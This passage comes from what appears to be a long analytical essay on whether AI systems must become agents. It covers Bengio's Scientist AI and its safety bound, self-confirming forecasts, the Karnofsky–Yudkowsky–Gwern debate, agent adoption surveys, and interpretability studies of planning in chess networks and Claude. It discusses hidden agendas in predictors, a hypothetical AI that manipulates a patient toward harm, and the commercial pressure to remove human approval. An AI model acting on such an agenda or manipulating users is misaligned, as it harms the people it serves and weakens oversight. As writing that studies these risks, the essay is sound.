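Drexler's argument is a good reply to the idea that broad capability requires an agent, but it is less reassuring about what happens when people connect many services. If a company sets one service to increase the company's revenue and lets it assign tasks to all the others, each task may be bounded while the system as a whole keeps pursuing revenue for years. Someone who treated the connected services as one system could reasonably call it an agent.

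### Scientist AI

The most detailed recent proposal comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. They hold that dangerous agency needs intelligence, goals and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the system's actions to giving probabilities, and is meant to give it no goals.

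Scientist AI has two parts. The first is a world model, which proposes theories about what caused the data and gives each one a weight:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

The second is an inference machine, a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. Ideally, this probability is the weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

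Suppose a bank's customers have withdrawn more cash than usual. Theory A, which is 20 bits long, is that people are preparing for a holiday. Theory B adds a rumour about bad loans and is 23 bits long, so it starts with an eighth of A's weight. The withdrawals have a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, so the weights are now in the ratio 8 × 0.1 to 1 × 0.4, which gives A two thirds of the total and B one third. If the chance that the bank will fail this month is 1 per cent under A and 13 per cent under B, the weighted average is 5 per cent. A system that used only the theory with the most weight would give 1 per cent.

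Real theories are much longer and there are too many to average over, so the network has to learn an approximation, partly from made-up examples that the world model generates. Because there is only one correct probability for the network to approach, more computing power should make it more accurate. Bengio and his co-authors concede that training could miss a good theory and that researchers had tried these methods only on small theories in particular fields.

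The system must also separate what people write from what is true. If a columnist writes that a bank is sound, the data record that he wrote it. Whether the bank is sound is a separate, hidden variable with its own probability. A language model trained only to continue text doesn't separate the two, and learns what a columnist is likely to write next.

Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to make its training data as probable as possible has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its makers gave errors on one class double weight. The toy spam filter was trained like that classifier, without the extra weight, so it has no goal under this definition, although it scored 0.49 on MacDermott's measure. The two results are compatible because the score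 concerns predicting the filter's behaviour, while the definition concerns whether the filter prefers one outcome to another.

The designers of Scientist AI give several reasons to expect that it would stay free of goals. It learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward for what happens after it answers. It keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a long-term plan. Each question has one correct answer, so it has no room to choose an answer for its effects. The exception is a question that assumes something impossible, because the probability is then zero divided by zero and any answer would fit. The designers want to screen such questions out.

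A theory could also contain a hidden agenda. The reply is that an agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits, for example, divide its starting weight by 2^10, or 1,024. This is persuasive if the agenda adds nothing to the explanation. But the data come largely from people, so a theory that explains the data has to describe agents with goals anyway, and a hidden agenda may add less length than it seems to. The paper calls for more research on this threat.

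### The 2026 safety argument and the state of the work

A later paper tries to put the safety case into mathematics. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be "consequence-invariant". Nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice of which version to keep may depend on what a predictor's answers would bring about once people use them. They then consider predictors that would probably cause serious harm even behind a guardrail, a check that withholds risky answers, and derive a bound:

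probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 50, the probability would be at most one in 20,000.

Those two numbers are invented, and the real ones matter more than the inequality. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated wrong answers, which a predictor is very unlikely to give by accident. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by coincidence. Both arguments are plausible, but neither provides a measured value. The paper also leaves out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on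 top of the predictor.

In June 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (Booth, 2025) reported that Bengio had launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to create Scientist AI. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts, but gives no finished algorithm for it. It also does not test whether current training methods would make the predictor as good at prediction as an ordinary language model, as its claims about capability require. LawZero's public summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says that the team has proposed experiments to test them.

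Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, which LawZero would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. LawZero's *Research* page also reports a finished experiment on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers disturbed the models' internal activity on one sentence, and the models could identify which one, often with perfect accuracy. The result may be relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment doesn't test Scientist AI, so the public evidence for the design is still mostly theoretical.

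### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a machine that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on the answers. Suppose a central bank publishes Scientist AI's estimate of the chance that the bank with the unusual withdrawals will fail. If the estimate is below 20 per cent, customers stay calm and the true chance is 5 per cent. If it is 20 per cent or more, they rush to withdraw their money and the true chance becomes 99 per cent.

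A forecast q is self-confirming if the chance of failure, once q is public, equals q. Here the central bank has two self-confirming forecasts, 5 per cent and 99 per cent. Any other forecast would be wrong once published. For example, a forecast of 30 per cent would start the run and so be far too low.

When forecasts are self-confirming, the most accurate one can be harmful. Error is commonly measured as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. For a self-confirming forecast that gives a probability q of failure, the average error is q × (1 − q), which is 0.0475 at 5 per cent and 0.0099 at 99 per cent. Training that rewarded accuracy on published forecasts would therefore favour the forecast that leads to a run, because a bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict. Consequence-invariance rules out this kind of training,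 but it does not by itself determine which forecast to publish.

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to ask a hypothetical question, such as how likely the bank is to fail if someone deletes the forecast before anybody reads it. If the answer is 5 per cent, publishing it does no harm. But if the bank is weaker and the answer is 25 per cent, publishing it would start the run, even though the answer is correct. A second copy of the system could check for this and withhold the answer, but if the central bank normally publishes a forecast every month, customers may notice that one is missing.

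In the 2026 version, the predictor can predict the effects of publishing a forecast, such as what would happen if the central bank published 5 per cent or 99 per cent. A separate program, written by people, then chooses which of the self-confirming forecasts to publish using an explicit rule that others can audit, and with a sensible rule it chooses 5 per cent.

Sometimes no forecast would remain accurate once published. Suppose a regulator guarantees all of a bank's deposits if the forecast chance of failure reaches 20 per cent, and otherwise does nothing. The actual chance of failure is 2 per cent with the guarantee and 30 per cent without it. Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing the forecast that comes closest to the probability that results from publishing it. Here, that forecast is just under 20 per cent, which is wrong by about ten percentage points, whereas any forecast of 20 per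 cent or more would be wrong by at least 18. Publishing it keeps the regulator from stepping in, so the bank is fifteen times as likely to fail as it would be with the guarantee. The guardrail might catch this, but only if its criteria covered harm from a forecast that is too low.

A rule that selects the forecast in which the bank survives has a goal by the 2025 paper's definition, because it favors one outcome over another. The 2026 paper accepts that a complete system may be an agent even if its predictor is not. But the goal is then in ordinary code, where an auditor can find and change it, as Samuel could with the sign on his piece-advantage term.

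## The case that tools turn into agents

Even if engineers can build a powerful machine that only gives answers, its owners may not leave it that way. Karnofsky's critics argued that turning such a machine into an agent takes very little work, that the danger is already present in the tool, and that agents will outcompete tools in the market and learn better than they do. Each claim could be true without the others, so each needs its own test.

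### How small the step is

Tallinn pointed out that a short loop could turn Karnofsky's program into an agent. His example in Karnofsky and Tallinn was a loop that repeatedly queries the program for the data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sends them. Karnofsky replied that a program that can only send data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person.

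Replacing "report" with "execute" in Karnofsky's pseudocode takes more work for some actions than for others. For a route planner, "execute" means driving a car through traffic, which has taken engineers decades. For a language model, many useful actions are already pieces of text, such as a command, a form or an email.

Suppose a woman asks a language model to move her Thursday dentist's appointment. On its own, the model can only draft a message for her to send. To make it an agent, a programmer puts it in a loop:

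1. Ordinary code gives the model her request and a description of the software tools available, here a calendar and an email account.
2. The model writes a request to use one of them, in an agreed format.
3. The code carries out the request and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of steps.

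The model first checks the calendar and finds that the woman is free on Friday after two. It then emails the surgery to ask for three o'clock. The surgery offers half past four, so the model checks the calendar again. At every step the model continues a text, as it did when it was a tool, and its parameters stay the same. But its third step depends on a reply that neither the woman nor the programmer had seen when the loop started.

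The loop takes few lines of code but requires a much more reliable model. If the model gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it will complete a 20-step task only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed 82 per cent of the time. A model that detects its mistakes can do better. Still, an error rate of one in twenty may make an agent useless even if a tool that makes suggestions would be very useful at the same rate.

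Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, prewritten code sets the order in which the system calls the model and software tools. In an agent, the model directs the process. A shop could handle refunds with a workflow in which the model classifies each complaint, the code looks up the order, the model drafts a reply and the code sends it. Nobody approves the reply, but the model never chooses what happens next. An agent could choose every step but wait for a person's approval before taking it. Removing the person and letting the model choose the path are therefore separate changes, and Karnofsky's swap makes only the first.

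Tallinn's point shows that building a machine as a tool gives little protection against an owner who wants an agent, but not that owners will want one. Karnofsky expected that people would not connect software to something that acts until they were "very confident" that this was safe. Tallinn doubted it. He gave a probability below 10 per cent, and probably below 1 per cent, that the first AGI would be a tool, have no side effects, and not be used to build another kind of AGI.

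Karnofsky himself described a gradual route from tool to agent. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he suggests that programmers could let a tool collect data without certain steps of human review, once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible engineering, but after enough such exemptions the tool becomes an agent, even if nobody decided to build one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

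Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, thought the hazard lay mainly in the search for a plan. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), he pointed out that Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which no real planner can do. To plan routes, he would use a search method that tries promising roads first and ignores most of the others. Some fast methods of this kind guarantee only that the route is within a known factor of the best. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 30 minutes, the program may return any route of up to 45 minutes. The route it returns depends on how the search works as well as on what the user asked for.

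Even a perfectly stated goal does not determine the plan. This hardly matters when choosing a route on a road map, but there are vastly more ways to cure a disease or rescue a bankrupt company, and a machine will return a plan that its search method happens to find easily.

Karnofsky suggested that the prediction function could be the human method of prediction, running on better hardware. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the Rubik's Cube. Computer scientists needed 30 years of mathematics and programming to produce a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. The brain's native way of planning can't do this, so people had to invent a different method and write it as code. A machine that planned better than humanity would presumably also have to do original research and write software, all within the step that Karnofsky called prediction.

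Yudkowsky also objected that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, selects a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a machine predicts that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to verify even that the protein will fold into the right shape, so anyone who approves the plan would be trusting it without being able to check it.

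This objection is good but too general, because people can often check an answer without understanding how anyone reached it. A laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells, for example. But there is no small, reversible test for a plan to reorganise a country's economy over twenty years. Human approval is therefore worth much more for some plans than for others, and it is probably worth least for the ambitious plans that people would most want from an AGI.

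Yudkowsky thought that requiring plans the user can understand would cause new problems. He repeated a reader's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine tells him, accurately, that he will soon die of it. It has predicted that he will then end his own life, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers instead score explanations by how good the outcome is, the machine may tell the patient something false that leads him to act well.

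Karnofsky's program displays the best action in a fixed format, as a map does, and doesn't choose its explanations by their effects, so the example doesn't describe his design fairly. But a fixed format works only for simple plans. With a plan of a million parts, something has to select what the user sees, and a selection made for its effect on the user is itself an action.

Developers of language models have moved some way towards that kind of selection by training models on people's ratings of the models' answers. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, notes that raters easily fall for fluent but wrong answers. Bengio's Scientist AI is partly an attempt to avoid this by never rewarding an answer for its effects.

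Yudkowsky did not claim that any particular failure was certain, and he accepted that a tool might be the best design. He also admitted that he had made little progress in saying precisely what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion. His reply therefore shows that a tool can be dangerous, but not how much safer it is than an agent with the same planner.

### Whether agents win commercially

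Gwern's commercial argument starts from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose an insurer's software takes nine minutes to assess a claim, and a clerk takes one minute to approve the result. Removing the clerk would save a tenth of the time. If the software becomes a hundred times faster, it needs 5.4 seconds, and the clerk accounts for 92 per cent of the total time. Removing the clerk would then make the process twelve times faster. The faster the software gets, the more speed its owner gains by removing the person. Wiener had worried about the same difference in speed between people and machines because it makes machines hard to control.

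Gwern's clearest example is high-frequency trading, where a firm whose software waits for a person's approval will lose every trade to one whose software doesn't. He finds it unsurprising that people at the trading firm Knight Capital could not step in before its losses mounted. The example is convincing for trading, where microseconds matter, but much less relevant to an architect who asks for a design and is happy to spend a day looking at it.

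Gwern's chess example concerns quality as well as speed. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer suggest moves and picked among them. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now mostly prepare openings. The human contribution shrank until it was often a handicap. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. Where people disagree about what counts as a good result, human judgement may stay useful for longer.

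Gwern also cites American military drones. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee them, and he reports signs that operators were starting to approve decisions without really reviewing them. By 2019, he writes, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people could only audit afterwards. The shortage of staff and competition from rival armies would create pressure to make drones autonomous even if they performed somewhat worse than drones overseen by people.

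YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy to increase a reward. The new system took account of how a recommendation affected what viewers did later. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the work's lead author called it "the largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". This is a company's judgement of its own product, and it measures success by YouTube's goals, which viewers may not have shared. Viewers saw a list of suggestions both before and after the change, so by Karnofsky's test the system was a tool both times, although the second version was trained to influence what they did later.

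Gwern suspects that Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, is a "secret agent" of the same kind. Drivers act on its routes and change the traffic, their phones send back data, and Google presumably runs experiments to increase use of the product. This remains a guess, because he gives no evidence that Google trains the choice of routes to increase use, and no one could check that by looking at the map.

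### Whether agents learn better

Gwern's more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. He argues that an agent can always choose only to answer, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes more. The best agent must therefore be at least as good as the best tool.

This is true of the best possible systems, but engineers have to train real ones. An agent with more options needs more data and computing power to learn which to use and when to use none, as Gwern partly acknowledges. The proof also covers only performance, not the additional harm a system could do with more options.

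His evidence from active learning, in which a system chooses its own training examples, is stronger. A system that chooses its examples can need far fewer of them. Suppose a potter wants to find the temperature at which a glaze starts to crack, to within one degree, in a range of 1,024 degrees. With temperatures picked at random, she would need about two thousand test firings. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, each firing halves it, and ten are enough because 2^10 is 1,024.

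But a program can choose the temperatures without being able to light the kiln. It recommends the next test, and the potter runs it and types in the result. Karnofsky had allowed for this when he said that a tool could recommend collecting more data. The saving comes from choosing each test well, and a person can still approve each one.

Gwern uses "action" very broadly, to include a network giving more weight to some parts of its input than to others, a network spending more computation on a hard problem, and a program searching for a better network design. These techniques improve performance, and "attention", the method of weighting the input, became standard in language models. But a spam filter that gives more weight to the first line of a message gains no new way to affect the world. The success of these techniques is therefore weak evidence that a system has to act in the world to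 be intelligent.

AlphaGo comes closer to what he needs. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it better than any human, because it could explore positions that never appeared in the records. A program that only imitates people may also fail badly against a strategy so poor that nobody in the records tried it.

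In 2011 Karnofsky told Tallinn that trial and error works when programmers fully understand the rules and can simulate the environment, as in chess. He thought a general intelligence would need a perfect simulation of the whole world, which seemed infeasible. AlphaGo fits his description of chess, since the rules of Go are simple and the system acted only inside a simulation while it learned. Its makers could still have used the finished network purely as an adviser, because training a system by letting it act doesn't commit anyone to letting it act afterwards.

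For some skills, a simulation may not be enough. Gwern describes a robot arm that has to learn to grip an object. A record of random movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system could learn little from it. The arm has to try its best movement so far, see what happens and try again. People could demonstrate some grips, but the system has to experiment to learn the ones they can't demonstrate.

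Language models are the strongest evidence against the claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents. They acquired a very wide range of abilities by predicting text that people had written, without choosing their data or acting on anything. Gwern remarks on how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after such training. This supports his broader case, because a model that can imitate an agent is easy to turn into one.

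### How the 2012 predictions fared

Karnofsky predicted in 2012 that AGI would work as a tool by default. In April 2023, a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, West (2023) asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* how that prediction had turned out. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that both sides were "fairly wrong", because AI had become far more general than the tool camp expected and yet was "extremely non-agentic". This reader was surprised by that combination, and thought Karnofsky's narrower claim had described the world of 2023 quite well. Another recalled that testers had to prod GPT-4 to show even rudimentary agency.

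Others expected this to change. One reader on the Forum promised to admit to being very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people. The writer of a reply on LessWrong, another online forum, credited Karnofsky with an early prediction but thought Gwern's was "winning out in the end", because developers were rushing to make language models agentic. These opinions come from a community that had argued about the question for years, so they are most useful as a record of what informed people could see at the time.

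*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents that were available to the public at the end of 2025. To be included, a product had to be able to change things on a computer and pursue a high-level goal through at least three uses of software tools without step-by-step instructions. Twenty-four of the 30 were launched or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, both appeared in 2022 and gained agentic features later, so these two tools did turn into agents.

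The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches.

| Type of product | Number in the index | Usual level of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with software tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 while people set them up, 3 to 5 once running |

The website of the AI Agent Index (2025) adds that autonomy is rising along with the number of releases. That number doesn't show what share of all AI use is agentic, because the index covers only agents. Many of the business products are also closer to what Anthropic calls workflows. Customers lay out the steps on a screen, and an event such as a new email then triggers them with nobody watching.

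Surveys suggest wide interest in agents but more limited use. A mid-2025 McKinsey survey, cited by Staufer and colleagues, found that 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. In ChapsVision's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, 51 per cent of respondents said they had agents in production, but only 24 per cent had what ChapsVision counted as a true agent. ChapsVision sells such software, so its figures need caution, though a vendor has little reason to understate adoption. The head of a Capital One project described in Fortune (2025) was similarly modest, saying that the bank's agents "have a bit of agency".

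Karnofsky's prediction about the default has therefore failed for leading commercial products, although it held for the first few years of language models. The evidence also counts against his expectation that people would wait until they were very confident of safety. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and only four agents had safety documentation separate from that of the underlying model. Companies may test more than they publish, and none of these products is the AGI he had in mind. But if the companies had been very confident of safety, more of them would probably have explained why.

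### Technical necessity or market choice

Almost all the products in the index run on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, which people also use just to answer questions. Much of the difference between the tool and the agent is in the software around the model. The level of autonomy also looks much more like a choice than a necessity, because the software's designers can set it. In HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, actions need a person's approval by default, but customers can let agents run in the background without it.

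Some tasks do require a loop of many steps that nobody can plan in advance. When a program crashes, for example, each error message determines what to try next. But a person can be part of that loop. A programmer could paste each message into a chat window, read the model's suggestion and run it herself. With the same model and the same information, she would get much the same repair, but it would take longer and use more of her time.

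The argument that tools must become agents is stronger when applied to training. If letting a model act and rewarding its successes produces abilities that prediction alone does not, as self-play did for AlphaGo, developers who refuse to train that way will have weaker models. Developers who do train that way could still sell the result as a tool, but its users would be getting advice from a policy that learned by pursuing rewards, which is the kind of tool Yudkowsky's objection concerns.

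A market choice can be about as hard to avoid as a technical necessity when all competitors face it. Karnofsky proposed handling such races with security measures against reckless people, but the companies in the index include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and their customers are asking for agents. Gwern allowed that regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some fields. That could not happen if tools had to turn into agents for technical reasons, but it would require competitors to accept the same limits.

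## Whether intuition marks an agent

The same language model can be a tool in one product and part of an agent in another. Intuition might seem to distinguish the two more clearly, because a machine that evaluates a position immediately does not seem to be following its programmer's instructions step by step, and people often describe their own best decisions as intuitive.

### Dreyfus and Simon on expert judgement

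The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought computers would fail at intuition. His *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) traces the opposite view back to Plato, who held that people have knowledge only if they can state it as explicit instructions. On this view, a cook who works by taste knows nothing about cooking. Leibniz had more respect for the unwritten skills of tradesmen, but he thought people could write these down too, because a practice was just a more complex and particular theory. Dreyfus saw artificial intelligence as the latest attempt to make knowledge explicit. He preferred Aristotle's observation that people need perception to apply a rule to a particular case. A second rule for applying the first would raise the same problem.

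Dreyfus argued that people see a situation as a whole and focus on what matters, largely because they have bodies with a practised mastery of their surroundings, whereas a digital computer has to start from isolated facts and work out which are relevant. He limited this argument to digital computers. He did not think the human mind was beyond the reach of science, and he accepted that someone could build an artificial agent from parts sufficiently like a person's.

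Herbert Simon denied that intuition was a special kind of process. In the early 1970s he and the psychologist William Chase showed players chess positions for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. Masters did far better than beginners with positions from real games, but lost most of this advantage when the pieces were placed at random. Simon concluded that an expert has stored many thousands of patterns, along with what to do about them, and that intuition is recognising one of them. Computers can store patterns too, and *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes Simon's 1995 claim that computers had been thinking for 35 years and that some of this thinking was "intuitive".

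In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert (1968) had already answered Dreyfus's early papers. He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that a problem was unsolvable. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry. Dreyfus also ignored that a computer with a million times the capacity might succeed where the machines of the 1950s had failed. Papert enjoyed reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, though this is weak evidence about expert intuition.

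Learned networks pose a problem for the views of both Dreyfus and Simon. Nobody has managed to write down the rules by which a strong Go player recognises a good position, and programs became very strong at Go only when engineers trained networks to judge positions instead. Dreyfus was therefore right about hand-written rules but wrong about what digital computers could do, since the networks run on them. His defenders can correctly reply that the multiplication and addition the networks perform are not rules about Go, but this reply gives up the claim that a machine limited to such operations can't acquire the skill.

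Simon was right that a machine can get expert judgement from learned patterns. But his account makes recognition sound like looking something up, separate from any calculation about future moves. Recent experiments on chess networks suggest that a single fast judgement can involve both.

### AlphaGo and move 37

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept judgement and calculation in separate parts. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its policy network, first trained to predict the moves of strong human players, gave each legal move a probability. Its value network estimated who would win from a given position. A search procedure explored possible continuations, using the policy network to choose which moves to try first and the value network to help score the positions they led to.

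On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, farther in than professionals would normally play in that situation. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and DeepMind's researchers said afterwards that the program had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000.

That estimate came from what AlphaGo had learned about human play, so a program that simply picked the most human-looking move would not have chosen move 37. The rule that guided the search shows how the move could still win. At each step, the search looks further into the move with the highest score:

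score = average value so far + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

The prior is the policy network's probability for the move, a visit is one exploration of a continuation, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 5 and values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. These numbers and those that follow are invented, except for the prior of one in 10,000.

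The obvious move has a prior of 0.4 and an average value of 0.10. After 10,000 visits, 9,000 of them to the obvious move, it scores about 0.12. The strange move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits, so its value counts as zero and it scores 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05. The search ignores it. After 62,500 visits, 50,000 of them to the obvious move, the obvious move scores 0.11 and the strange one 0.125, so the search tries the strange one. If the value network rates the new position at 0.30, the strange move's score rises to about 0.36. The search keeps returning to it as long as the opponent's replies don't lower its value too much. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

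Move 37 is therefore a poor example of pure intuition. AlphaGo's fast judgement about which moves people play rated it very unlikely, and the program had to evaluate the resulting positions and search at length to overrule that judgement. We can't tell from the one-in-10,000 figure how much the value network and the search each contributed. AlphaGo's makers did not foresee the move, but it served the aim they had set, which was to win.

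### Strong chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested how far judgement alone can go in chess, without search. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, they took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. At 50 milliseconds each, the 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

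The researchers then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates. The network rates each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest rating, without explicitly calculating the opponent's replies. In fast games on Lichess it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move of the solution right. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

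Ruoss and colleagues also compared their network with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing itself, and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas.

| System | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 2470 | 95.6% |
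| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | 95.4% |

Search still helps a great deal. By the standard rating formula, Leela with search should score about 96 per cent against its own policy network. Comparisons between different systems are rougher, because the systems differed in their training and in the information they had about the game.

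The DeepMind program also had a little help from search. In overwhelmingly winning positions it tended to play indecisively, because many moves had ratings near 100 per cent and it had no memory of its previous plan. When all of its top five moves rated above 99 per cent, the researchers used Stockfish to confirm this and choose among them. This affected only games the program was already winning easily, so it doesn't undermine the main result.

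A bigger qualification is that the network learned its judgement from Stockfish, an engine that searches. Stockfish searched ahead before training began, and training compressed the results into the network's parameters. Leela's policy network learned similarly, by matching the moves that a search had favoured. Something like this may happen in people when a chess player works out a trick slowly the first time and sees it immediately ten years later.

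### Look-ahead inside a single judgement

A network may still look ahead after its search program is removed. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters and chooses a move in one pass. They kept 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

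In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If the network rates the knight move highly based only on the current position, its internal activity for h4 should not be especially important.

The researchers tested this by making a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the best move. They ran the network on both versions and copied its internal activity for one square from the altered version into the original. Copying the activity for the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. They also tested the other squares, except the altered square and the first move's destination. Among these, the square with the largest effect in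 each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection inside the network that often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this connection, a single number, to zero was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 or less. They also trained a simple program to read the third move's destination from the network's internal activity. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the network had random parameters.

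This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because two of the three tests changed what the network did. But the puzzles were unusually hard, and the researchers did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested this on 609 puzzles that had an alternative solution. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, as we would expect if it were comparing them. He also found weak traces of the seventh move in the network.

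These results complicate the definition of intuition as a fast judgement made without stepping through alternatives. Leela's policy network answers in one pass and looks intuitive to a user, but on some hard puzzles it apparently does something like considering alternatives within its layers. We can't tell from the speed of an answer, or from the absence of a search program, whether a system planned.

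### When fast judgement overrides the plan

Judgement and look-ahead can also conflict within the same network. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move that Leela's policy network would have chosen after each of its layers. Using the same filters for both sets, they collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right move ranked first in the middle of the network but not at the end, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

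The tests that Jenner's team had used indicated that the look-ahead was still working in these failures. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, nearly half ended in checkmate, and the final layers usually replaced the winning move with a quieter one. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

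A preference for safety probably helps the network in ordinary games. But on these puzzles the network wasn't simply following its training objective, because the search that supplies its training targets would have put 93 per cent of visits on the right move.

Fast judgement and planning are partly separable in the chess network Leela. Researchers can weaken a habit of playing safely while the look-ahead continues, but they can't remove one system and keep the other, as they could by switching off AlphaGo's search, because both developed in the same network from the same training. Sandmann and colleagues ran their causal tests on only one version of Leela, and they measured "safety" with concepts from Stockfish, which may not match the ones Leela uses.

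### Planning inside language models

Chess may favour look-ahead more than most tasks do, so writing is a useful comparison. Anthropic's experiment with rhyming couplets, in which suppressing "rabbit" produced a line ending in "habit", comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports planned rhyme words in about half of the poems examined. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended the line with that word 70 per cent of the time.

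In the carrot poem, the intervention worked only at the line break, before the new line began. The planned word also affected the words leading up to it, such as the "like" in "like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) calls it improvisation when a model writes without such a plan.

Finding a future word in a model's internal activity doesn't prove that the model is planning. A program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on doesn't plan, even though its later outputs are predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses this example and sets two conditions for planning. A representation of the future word must cause the model to write that word, and also to write suitable words before it. A model that plans should complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it already represents "accountant".

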